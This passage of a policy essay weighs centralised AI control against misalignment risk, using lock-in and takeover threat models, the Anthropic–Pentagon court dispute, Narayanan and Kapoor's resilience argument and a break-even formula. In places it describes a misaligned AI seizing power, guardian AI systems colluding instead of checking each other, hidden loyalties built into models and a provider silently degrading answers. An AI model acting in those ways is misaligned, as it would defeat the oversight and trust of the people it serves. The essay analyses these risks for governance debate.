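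In a later post for Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand, though he admitted that this involved a lot of guesswork. He also warned that people who want a world government to deal with global catastrophic risks could be preparing the way for a greater danger. That criticism applies directly to the strongest forms of centralised control over AI.

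AI could solve the problem of succession. A dictator who trusted an AI system would not have to hand power to a person with ideas of their own. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman worked through this possibility in 2022, in a study of AGI and lock-in. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Computers can store a detailed description of somebody's values, or a whole AI system that holds them, and can copy it without losing information.
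2. With enough care, people could build institutions out of such systems that go on pursuing those values faithfully. If one copy drifted, the others could detect the change and restore it.
3. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for millions of years, and perhaps much longer.

The condition for the last step is demanding. A national project with serious foreign rivals would not meet it, because another state could still defeat the country or show its citizens a better way to live. Bostrom's warning that a world government would be a single point of failure has the most force here. If a faction captures one state among many, the others can shelter its exiles, outcompete it or go to war with it, but no other state would remain to do so if the faction captured a world government.

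80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* relates this outcome to what the philosopher Toby Ord calls an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia". Ord counts it as an existential catastrophe because people would lose the chance of a good future, even though they survived. A truly perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction, or possibly worse.

Nobody can test a prediction that a regime will last millions of years. The ruler might change their mind, the allies who founded the regime might quarrel over what to tell their AI, or a fault in the AI might appear only after centuries. But even fifty years of rule that nobody can end would be a disaster, especially if the precaution that led to it turned out to be unnecessary.

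This danger depends on the form of control. A licensing agency may be corrupt or partisan, but it does not own the most powerful AI in the country. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of harmful lock-in as high under a US national project and only middling under a halt. During a halt, nobody has a superintelligence to command. The danger would return when the halt ended, because somebody would decide who could resume first, and the agency that had enforced the halt might be reluctant to give up its inspection powers.

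### Why success at alignment raises the danger

A dictator can rely on an AI system only if it does what the dictator wants. A misaligned superintelligence couldn't keep anyone in power, because it would eventually take power for itself. So the more obedient researchers make AI, the more dangerous whoever controls it becomes, and the whole trade-off over centralised control depends on this relationship.

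Suppose a single project builds superintelligence, and if the system obeys the people in charge, there is a 10% chance that they will use it to make themselves impossible to remove. If the probability of misalignment is 80%, the system has a 20% chance of obeying, so the overall chance of entrenchment is 2%. If the probability of misalignment is 5%, the chance of entrenchment is 9.5%. These figures are invented, but for any fixed chance that the people in charge would misuse an obedient system, entrenchment becomes more likely as misalignment becomes less likely. Concentrated power does the most harm if alignment succeeds, and in many of the cases where it does, merging AI projects into one was not needed to prevent a misalignment catastrophe.

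The calculation assumes that an aligned system obeys its holder in everything, but developers could train a system to follow ordinary instructions and refuse to help with a coup. Success at alignment would then protect against both misalignment and a coup, but only if the developers wanted it to and left no hidden exception for themselves. The leaders of a single project would find such an exception easier to conceal.

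A coup could also lead to an AI takeover. Someone who seizes power with AI has to give it control over weapons, police and communications, and can't easily rely on other people to keep it in check after pushing most of them aside. If the AI is less loyal than it seems, much of what could have stopped it from taking power is already gone. So if alignment is only partly successful, a human power grab could make a catastrophe from misalignment more likely.

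### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

In 2026 American courts had to consider what a government may do when an AI developer refuses a request. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Both are among the uses that would help most in a coup, because surveillance can identify opponents and autonomous weapons can replace soldiers who might not fire on them.

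The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk twice, under separate statutes, according to a court filing by Anthropic (2026). The label bars defence contractors from using the company's models on defence contracts, MeriTalk reported. It was also the legal basis for the Trump administration's plan to cut all ties with Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). A lawyer for the company argued that the government normally keeps this label for firms from countries it regards as adversaries, and that it could simply not buy Claude if the model did not meet its needs (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)).

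The courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one of the designations in March and ruled it unlawful in August. She found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it. She also noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with the company after the designation, which cast doubt on whether it really feared sabotage.

A federal appeals court in Washington let the other designation stand, first in April, while the case continued, and then in a 2–1 judgment on 25 September. In April the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supply during an active conflict. In September the majority found enough support for the Pentagon's view that the armed forces might not be able to depend on Claude because of its built-in limits and the contract dispute, according to ABC News' *Federal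 appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that under the statute a company that openly enforces limits on the use of its product is not the kind of risk that justifies blacklisting. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

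Anthropic could refuse because it was a separate company, with other customers and the right to sue. The public learned what the government had asked for, and two judges accepted the company's argument. Staff of a government project who objected to the same uses could resign or leak, but they would have no contract to withhold. The case also shows how expensive a refusal can be, and this one may not have prevented anything. Having several developers makes it easier for one of them to refuse, but it also makes the refusal less effective, because the government may get what it wants from another.

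The Pentagon had some reason for concern, since armed forces need equipment that works when they use it, and nobody elected Anthropic's managers to decide how a country defends itself. But the majority's reasoning makes it harder to prevent coups through the design of AI. A model that refuses certain orders from those in power is one of the main technical safeguards against a coup, and an American court has accepted that such restrictions can be grounds for excluding a supplier.

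### Legitimacy and insulation from other people

One objection to a single project is that it would be illegitimate for any group to acquire enough power to take over the world, even if its leaders never intended a coup and whatever they did with that power. Other countries, organisations and individuals would abruptly lose their influence over the future without having agreed to it. Many of them might be happy with what followed, but they would live as they did only because someone else allowed it. Under the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, they would be unfree, just as a slave with a kind master is.

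Persuading people to share one's values is legitimate by this standard, and growing rich by selling them things they want is legitimate by the ordinary standards of present society. An international coalition would be more legitimate than one country or company, provided that citizens had really agreed to it and could oversee it. That kind of agreement takes time, which a coalition might not have if AI were advancing very fast. Bostrom calculates that a purely American project would give 95.8% of the world's population no say, even if every American had an equal say in it.

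People might reasonably accept an illegitimate arrangement if the alternative were extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely would find it much harder to justify.

A related objection is that power can corrupt those who hold it. Most people behave tolerably well partly because they depend on others, who can criticise them, refuse to work with them or compete with them. Great power removes much of this pressure. Friends and colleagues become subordinates with reasons to flatter, and the powerful person's mistakes harm everybody else more than they harm that person. Someone decent enough to be trusted with central control of AI might not stay that way after ten years in charge. An institution that seems likely to control the world will also attract people who want that power.

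The same reasoning applies to organisations, including those founded for safety. Their members could do terrible things and tell themselves it was necessary to prevent something worse. A project created to stop misaligned AI would always have that excuse. It could describe any competitor as a threat to humanity, and its secrecy would make the claim hard to check.

### Would several companies be any better?

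Defenders of a merger can reply that power may become concentrated even without one. A few very large companies already build the leading models. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow until one company has capabilities that no rival or government can match. Its chief executive might then have exclusive access to the best systems and the opportunity to give them a hidden loyalty, with less accountability than an elected president has. Forethought accepts that the case against a merger depends on how much power separate projects would concentrate. If they would concentrate nearly as much as a merged project, merging them adds little to the danger.

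The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe could also continue under any number of developers. Five companies that replace a country's workers and officials with AI might leave its citizens about as dispensable as one company would. Competition would give people better access to AI but would not by itself make anyone need their labour.

Several projects offer some protection that a single one can't. A plotter would have to corrupt or defeat more projects, and each has a reason to look for faults in the others. How well this works depends on whether they stay independent. If three companies colluded, or one government could command all of them, the result would be close to a single project. If advanced AI makes attack much easier than defence, though, spreading it widely might put the means of mass destruction into many hands. Someone who expects that may still prefer one well-guarded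 project.

### Human takeover and AI takeover compared

If a merger lowers the risk of an AI takeover but raises the risk of a human one, its value depends partly on which would be worse. Defenders of centralising can also argue that a human takeover would be less bad because a human would still be in charge. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Davidson tentatively leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad.

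Davidson first compares how humans and AI systems acquire their values. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from both when nobody catches them. Developers try to reward models only for being helpful, honest and kind, and they can monitor a model's behaviour much more closely than society monitors a person's. The humans who would seize absolute power would also tend to be more self-obsessed and callous than most people, and some might be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely in an AI.

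But an AI that has seized power is not typical either, because its developers have plainly failed to align it. Since nobody knows what future systems will value, the worst of them could be very bad. AI could have better values than humans on average and still be worse in the cases where it seizes power. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the goodness of human values follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that for AI the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 2. If only those who score below −1 would seize power, humans who do so average about −1.5 and AI systems about −2.1.

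Davidson thinks this effect is weaker than it looks, because a takeover mainly shows that the AI would not accept human control, and such an AI could still have fairly good aims. But Davidson concedes that developers will probably train future systems mostly on automated tasks, which reward getting things done rather than kindness. An AI with the resulting drives might fill the future with activity that is almost worthless from a human point of view.

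Readers of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong raised stronger objections. One pointed out that neural networks often learn goals quite different from those their trainers intended, and saw no reason to expect advanced systems to have goals that people would recognise. The same reader argued that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human takeover to end in extinction, because hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out. Most human desires, even the desire to be feared, require other people. Life under a terrible human ruler may also improve one day, which is impossible after extinction.

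Another reader answered that nobody has ever held this kind of power. Conquerors spared people partly because they needed them. A dictator with obedient AI would have no such need, and could replace nearly everyone with machines that were better company. Such a ruler might still behave more mildly, because a ruler with perfect security and unlimited wealth gains little by mistreating anyone, unless that ruler enjoys cruelty.

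The argument from extinction seems to me the strongest of these, but it is somewhat weaker if AI can keep a regime in place for a very long time, because things are then less likely to improve later.

Whether a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover also depends on how hard alignment is. One researcher in the discussion accepted Davidson's view if alignment is easy but rejected it if alignment is hard, because an AI that took over would then probably have worse values. So if the risk of misalignment is high, an AI takeover is both more likely and more likely to be terrible, and even a bad human ruler may be preferable. If the risk is moderate, an AI takeover is less likely and perhaps less terrible, but a human with an obedient superintelligence is just as dangerous.

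## What else is lost if AI is less dangerous than feared?

A central authority over AI could do harm even if nobody abused it. It could delay useful products, keep researchers away from the systems they need to study, and leave society relying on a single barrier. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed economies, but over decades. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep AI under control without drastic policies, and consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They argue that organisations try out a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system that took its instructions too literally would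 fail early. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can tackle by examining the system's internals.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about people who use AI for their own ends, from terrorists to companies whose practices increase inequality. Measures to contain a superintelligence would concentrate power over AI, even though protecting people from one another often requires spreading it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, these measures would guard against an unlikely threat while worsening problems that are much more likely.

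### How nonproliferation could backfire

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly against nonproliferation, which for them includes export controls, licences to build or distribute powerful AI, and bans on open-weight models. Developers of open-weight models publish the numerical parameters (the "weights") so that anyone can download and modify them. Restricting AI development to a single project, or halting it, would be a much stricter form of the same policy.

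Besides the danger of entrenchment, nonproliferation leaves customers with fewer alternatives when a supplier treats them badly. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* gives an example from mid-2026. Anthropic had adopted a policy that could silently worsen its model's answers when users seemed to be training a competing system, and it reversed course after researchers complained. High training costs are already concentrating the market. A licensing scheme would concentrate it further, and a single project would leave only one supplier.

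When many products run on one model, they share its flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor recall the worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. The AI Futures Project's rebuttal, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), argues that this is not enough to show that wider access to AI helps governments cope with surprises. It gives the example of a government that must quickly tighten sanctions on terrorists, which would be easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Both points can be true, because a dominant supplier spreads a flaw further but can also repair it for everyone at once. The most worrying flaws are therefore those that do their damage before anyone finds them.

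Keeping AI scarce is also a brittle defence, because a society that counted on it would have few others if someone leaked the weights, an alignment method failed, or a hostile state learned to train its own models. It may not have long to prepare. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so an American ban on publishing weights would not get rid of them. This is a strong argument against relying on scarcity to stop criminals and terrorists, who can do harm with a model that is half a year old. It is weaker for a misaligned superintelligence, because the first such system might do irreparable harm before anyone copied it, and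 a lead of a few months could be valuable if the leader used it to pause.

Safety research would also suffer, since much of it needs deep access that only the permitted developers' staff would have. Konwinski describes safety as error correction, and says medicine and aviation improved because many talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. Outsiders can examine open-weight models, but the most feared faults may appear first in stronger, closed systems. A central authority could give outside researchers access to those systems, though it would lose some secrecy.

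Enforcement of a halt at a fixed level of AI capability would probably have to become harsher over time. The methods for building capable models are widely known, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of reaching any given level, so regulators would have to stop smaller and smaller groups from passing it. Inspectors who now need to watch a few enormous data centres might later have to watch ordinary ones, and then control what researchers may publish. An agency that supervised only the frontier could focus on a handful of companies, because the newest models remain extremely expensive.

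Rising enforcement costs are therefore mainly an objection to a halt. The objections about suppliers, shared flaws and researchers' access apply mainly to a single project. The AI Futures Project argues that real nonproliferation proposals mostly restrict what large companies may do or bind states by treaty. Such rules hold back the leaders, so they could reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of misalignment.

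Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that developers who distrust users may leave safety decisions to the model itself, and then give it more private data so that it can judge what users intend. Measures meant for safety would then give AI systems the autonomy and access that a misaligned system would need.

### Resilience and its four groups of policies

As an alternative, Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, which they define, following Marchant and Stevens, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". They doubt that regulators can identify most of AI's risks before people use it. Making companies pay for harm afterwards works somewhat better, but it is often hard to prove what caused the harm, and fear of lawsuits can discourage useful development. Resilience means preparing to limit damage, whatever causes it.

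A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, so restricting the model would hinder both. Spam filters, safer browsers and staff training stop fraudulent emails whether a person or a model wrote them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such defences to help against misaligned AI too.

They sort the policies into four groups:

- Governments strengthen society in general, for instance by protecting a free press and fair labour markets.
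- Governments build the knowledge and skills that good policy needs. They fund research on AI risks, hire technical experts, cooperate with other countries and require developers of high-stakes systems to be transparent.
- Governments adopt defences that would help whatever AI turns out to be. These include early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and incentives for defenders to use AI.
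- Governments spread AI, and authority over it, more widely. They promote competition, including through open releases of models, make AI broadly available for defence, and divide oversight among several regulators.

Most of this is uncontroversial. The AI Futures Project recommends several of the same measures, including transparency rules, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It regards Narayanan and Kapoor as roughly "75% allies".

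Narayanan and Kapoor concede that spreading AI and authority more widely will help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. Advocates of centralised control oppose this but face the same trade-off. Spreading AI limits the power of any one developer but increases the number who could make a fatal mistake.

Their advice is to spread AI cautiously for now and to be ready to change course. Governments could reverse some of these policies fairly easily, for example by merging regulators they had kept separate. But *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. No later government can recall every copy. An open release is therefore as hard to reverse as the power of an entrenched ruler, though it gives away only that model and whatever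 others manage to build on it. The AI Futures Project thinks corporate AI will become dangerous long before open-source AI does, and it does not want to ban open-source AI while leaving corporate AI alone.

Resilience also has a practical weakness, which Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in a later essay. It depends on action by legislatures, agencies, hospitals, schools and many others, and the US government is not known for organising such efforts well. A president can restrict a few AI companies much faster than that. So the realistic alternative to centralising may be only a partial resilience programme.

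### Extraordinary interventions and the encryption precedent

That later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, answers the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praises *AI as Normal Technology* as one of the wisest pieces on AI, but asks what happens if it is wrong. AI that writes its own code might build a better successor, which builds a better one in turn, until AI's abilities strain the economy, the law and government. The essay interprets Thompson as supporting restrictions on what AI companies may release.

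Kapoor and Narayanan give three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of expected harm rather than harm that has happened. It also burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration. The more of these marks an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan call export controls on chips modest, and they rank voluntary testing before release low on the scale.

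A single project that a president created under the Defense Production Act would probably have all three marks, while a licensing law passed by Congress would not bypass normal government. Whether the mark about responsibility applies depends on which danger the government wants to prevent. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote with misuse in mind, and if terrorists misuse a model, the company that made it is at most indirectly responsible. But if a model escapes control, its developer caused the harm. Restricting developers is therefore easier to justify as a safeguard against misalignment than against misuse, provided the danger is real.

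Kapoor and Narayanan cite the US government's treatment of encryption as a warning. Officials feared that criminals would use encryption to hide from the police, so the government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a "backdoor" that would let it read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and online banking and commerce came to depend on encryption.

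Prosecutors closed their case against Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, in 1996 without charging him. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the export rules for encryption source code were unconstitutional. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in 2000 before the court could rule again. The restrictions also did harm that outlasted them. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could make many websites fall back on the deliberately weak encryption that the old export rules had encouraged.

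The encryption precedent shows a government restricting a valuable technology because it expected harm, and making people less safe as a result. But encryption is mainly a means of protection, and officials feared losing an investigative tool, not that a single copy of PGP might destroy civilisation. The government also gave way within about a decade, which is some evidence that extraordinary powers can be temporary when courts, companies and programmers remain free to fight them.

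Nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation. Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that governments could repeat it with AI, because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. Published models have no such bottleneck, but training frontier models still depends on specialised chips.

### The cost of delayed benefits

If AI is fairly safe, every month of unnecessary delay deprives people of something useful, and economists can measure part of that loss. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a random sum between $1 and $500. From 1,908 answers in March 2026, they estimated that the average user would want $124.50 a month, or $172 billion a year across 115 million users. By July the estimate had reached $183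 billion, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker, *What is generative AI worth?*

These totals are very uncertain. The median user wanted only about $11, and if everyone valued the tools at that amount, the March total would be about $16 billion. About 12% of respondents refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, they account for nearly half of the average, and they might want much more. The offers were hypothetical, and people who answer online surveys may be keener on technology than others. The estimate also leaves out the profits of AI companies, harms such as the loss of skills, and any effect on the pace of scientific discovery.

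A halt would cost less than $183 billion, because people could keep the tools they already have and would lose only the improvements. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the annual benefit rose by $56 billion. About $31 billion of this came from existing users valuing the tools more highly, which may reflect better models, more practice or both. Most of the rest came from new users, and a halt would not necessarily stop people from starting to use the tools. The average valuation fell slightly from March to July 2026. On these figures, a one-year halt might cost American consumers anything from almost nothing to several tens of billions of dollars.

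Surveys cannot put a price on cures that have not been invented, but *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) measures the loss from waiting in lives. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would bring rejuvenation medicine, raising average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. If the only choice were between launching it now and never launching it, launching would raise the life expectancy of people now alive as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If the medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33% (1 − 40/60).

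When Bostrom's model includes safety research that reduces the risk over time, the best delay before launching AI is usually less than ten years. If the risk is low to begin with, the best choice in the model is to launch at once, unless safety research is progressing exceptionally fast. The calculation counts only people alive today. The same reasoning would also justify killing 97% of humanity immediately to give the survivors 1,400 years each, which hardly anyone would accept. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

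Anyone who thinks AI is a normal technology should expect a much smaller loss from delay than Bostrom does. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that clinical trials can hold up new medicines even if AI speeds up their discovery. If so, a two-year delay to stronger models may make little difference to when patients are treated. A short delay would lead to millions of deaths only if AI would otherwise transform medicine very quickly, and a system powerful enough to do that could also do enormous damage if it were misaligned. Critics of centralised control therefore cannot easily argue both that AI is a normal technology and that a brief pause would be a humanitarian disaster.

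### When attack is easier than defence

Resilience depends on defenders keeping up with attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan see some grounds for optimism in computer security. Programs that search software for weaknesses have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems and can repair what they find. But Kapoor and Narayanan also recall a period when viruses and worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. They accept that AI might upset it again, and that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk.

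Biology is a harder case. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk, because AI could cause a disaster just by making pathogens easier to design and produce, without acting on its own. According to the critique, frontier models already give meaningful help with this. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous substances. Those measures are worth taking in any case, but a mistake in biology is harder to correct than one in software, because a vaccine takes months to develop, manufacture and distribute, while a company can send a security update to millions of computers in a day.

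Even if there were no risk of misalignment, there may be good reasons to withhold some AI capabilities from the public. A regulator could do that by restricting particular models or functions, without merging the developers.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to help people defend against misalignment by detecting deceptive AI. The AI Futures Project objects that if the attackers' and the defenders' systems are both misaligned, "there is no defense". In its scenario, American and Chinese systems that are supposed to guard against each other make a deal with each other instead. The project accepts that defence may be possible if only some systems are misaligned. Resilience is therefore most useful in a moderate-risk world, where people can trust most of the AI they use for protection, and much less useful in a high-risk world, where they can trust none of it.

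### Does AI still look like a normal technology?

*AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, predicted that AI's effects on the economy would take decades. A year later, the economic figures still fitted this prediction fairly well. Thompson noted in May 2026 that American growth was about average and unemployment was below 5%.

Some of their other predictions have held up less well, including that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a projection that AI will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027, and an experiment in which GPT-4 usually out-argued people when it had personal information about its opponent. The experiment does not settle the claim about persuasion, because winning a debate is different from getting someone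 to act against their own interests. The critique also cites new mathematical proofs, including an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in geometry. Results like these make it hard to believe that human ability is close to a natural limit in most intellectual work.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since made their position more explicit. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. In November Kapoor and colleagues wrote that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They take self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced, but the agents were from mid-2026, and the group plans to repeat the tests as models improve.

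They still maintain that people and organisations change slowly, and that this limits how fast AI can change society. That may well be true of hospitals and factories, but it is less reassuring about misalignment, because a laboratory that uses AI to build better AI does not have to wait for anyone else to adopt it. The AI Futures Project made this objection in 2025. It expects the most aggressive users, above all the AI companies, the government and the armed forces, to set the pace.

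The criticism of nonproliferation, however, does not depend on slow progress in AI. If strong models become cheap and common within months of their invention, a society that has relied on keeping them scarce will be worse off than if progress were slow. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's essay as a whole but accepts that its conclusions about resilience and decentralisation could still hold. Rapid progress is a bigger problem for their recommendation to spread AI more widely, which depends on people having time to notice and correct a misaligned system.

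## At what level of risk does centralised control stop being worth its cost?

For Bostrom, the reason for universal surveillance and a world government grows stronger roughly in proportion to the probability that the world is vulnerable. But the harm that a captured world government could do does not depend on that probability, and would be just as great if the danger that justified the government had been imaginary.

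If the benefit of centralised control grows with the risk of misalignment and the harm it does stays the same, the two are equal at some level of risk. A simple inequality shows what that level is and what it depends on.

### The break-even rule

Count a misalignment catastrophe as a loss of 1, and measure every other harm against it. Centralising is then worthwhile if

p × r > q × L + c

where:

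- p is the probability of a misalignment catastrophe if control stays as it is and developers take ordinary precautions.
- r is the share of that probability that centralising removes.
- q is the extra probability of entrenched bad rule that centralising creates.
- L is how bad entrenched bad rule would be compared with the catastrophe.
- c is the sum of all other costs, such as delayed medicines and weaker outside research.

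Centralised control is worth its cost when it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than its expected cost, q × L + c. The break-even risk is therefore (q × L + c) / r, where r is the fraction of the risk that control removes.

Suppose, for illustration, that centralising would halve the risk (r = 0.5) but add a 5% chance of entrenched bad rule (q = 0.05). Suppose also that such rule would be 80% as bad as the catastrophe (L = 0.8), and that the other costs come to 0.01. The total cost is then 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.01 = 0.05, and the break-even risk is 0.05 / 0.5, or 10%. For that cost, centralising brings a gain of 0.25 in a high-risk world (p = 50%) but only 0.01 in a moderate-risk world (p = 2%).

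A government that does not know which of these worlds it is in can average their risks, weighted by how likely it thinks each world is. The average reaches 10% when the high-risk world has a one-in-six probability. On these figures, a government should centralise even if it thinks the moderate-risk world is up to five times as likely, because it stands to lose much more by failing to act in the high-risk world.

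If the catastrophe would kill everyone and only people now alive count, a value of 0.01 for c is equivalent to about 80 million deaths, more than occur worldwide in a normal year. Anyone who expects little loss from delay can choose a lower value, but cutting c to 0.001 only lowers the break-even risk from 10% to 8.2%, because most of the harm from centralised control in this example comes from the danger of entrenchment.

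### How far the threshold moves

The answer is much more sensitive to q and r. With L and c as before, the break-even risk is:

| Share of risk removed (r) | q = 1% | q = 5% | q = 10% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.4% | 6.7% | 12% | 23% |
| 50% | 3.6% | 10% | 18% | 34% |
| 25% | 7.2% | 20% | 36% | 68% |
| 10% | 18% | 50% | 90% | Never worthwhile |

Two people who agree that the risk of misalignment is 15% can therefore still disagree about whether to centralise control of AI. One may expect centralisation to remove three quarters of that risk and add a 1% chance of entrenchment, while the other expects it to remove a quarter and add a 10% chance.

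If centralising worsens a race, r can be negative. For example, a national project might provoke a foreign rival and so raise the risk of catastrophe by a fifth (r = −0.2). If p is 2%, the total harm is 0.054, nearly all of it from the ordinary costs. If p is 50%, the total harm is 0.15, because the race alone adds ten percentage points to the risk. In this case, a higher risk of misalignment is a stronger reason to oppose the project. Forethought doubts that an American merger would lower the risk of an AI takeover, which would imply that r is close to zero. If r is zero, no level of risk could justify the merger as a safeguard against misalignment.

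There is little evidence about q. Caplan's guess of a 5% chance of a lasting world totalitarian government is one of the few published estimates of anything similar, but it covers a thousand years and does not isolate the effect of centralising AI. q should include only the risk that centralising adds, which could be small if power would become concentrated anyway. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a commentary on an AI Futures Project plan to slow AI down, expects the present course to end in "oligarchy or extinction". Someone who agrees may think that a well-designed central authority adds nothing to the danger of entrenchment. If q is zero, the break-even risk in the example falls to 2%.

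The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey of AI experts which suggests that democracy may be in danger even without a merger. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of today's eight largest democracies will be authoritarian by 2040. This could support centralising, if doing so would add little to a danger that already exists, or count against it, if it would give an aspiring autocrat the one tool that was still missing. The forecast also concerns authoritarian government in general, which citizens have often managed to end.

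A ruler needs obedient AI to become impossible to remove, so q should also be somewhat lower when misalignment is likely. If the 5% in the example applies only when the AI obeys, the break-even risk falls from 10% to 9.6%. That correction is too small to matter near the threshold, but it matters more when the risk is very high. At a p of 80%, q falls to 3%.

### Alignment difficulty and the choice of strategy

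A person who becomes more pessimistic about alignment will raise p, but may also have to lower r. A single project mainly offers time, if its lead is long enough to let it slow down. Extra time does little good if ordinary methods would have worked anyway, or if alignment is so hard that no project could solve it before its lead ran out. It is most valuable between these extremes, when a few more years of research would be enough to solve the problem.

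Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that competing developers face a 2% risk of catastrophe if alignment is easy, 40% if it is moderately hard, and 95% if it is unachievable. A single project halves the risk in the moderate case and leaves it unchanged in the other two. A halt, if it holds, reduces the risk by 70% in all three cases.

| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
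| Probability that alignment is easy | 60% | 20% |
| Probability that it is of middling difficulty | 30% | 30% |
| Probability that it is out of reach | 10% | 50% |
| Risk of catastrophe without centralising | 23% | 60% |
| Reduction from a single project | 6 points | 6 points |
| Reduction from a halt | 16 points | 42 points |

The pessimist's estimate of the risk is more than twice the optimist's, yet both should value the single project equally, because in both cases it removes six percentage points of risk, barely more than the illustrative cost of five. The value of the halt, however, rises with the risk, because if alignment is out of reach, only not building the system helps. But if alignment stays out of reach, the halt has to last indefinitely, and its cost, c, grows as the world goes without whatever benefits aligned superintelligence might have brought.

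Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024), in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, match strategies to the difficulty of alignment in more detail, using a ten-point scale. At levels 1 to 3, existing techniques such as training on human feedback are enough. Levels 4 to 7 require methods that are still experimental, such as probes of a model's internal workings, or oversight techniques that keep up as models become more capable. From level 8 upwards, alignment either requires fundamentally new approaches or is impossible. Their other variable is how soon transformative AI arrives, and they count less than five years as short and more than twenty as long.

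They compare three strategies:

- Under Cooperative Development, several developers continue under regulation while they and governments build defences against dangerous AI. It works best if alignment is fairly easy and there is plenty of time. With very little time, the incentives to race are too strong.
- Under Strategic Advantage, one country or a small coalition tries to build aligned AI first, through a nationalised project or a few companies that work closely with the government. This becomes more attractive when time is short or alignment is moderately difficult.
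- Under a Global Moratorium, states stop development above some level of capability. This is the only viable strategy if alignment is very hard, unless transformative AI is a long way off.

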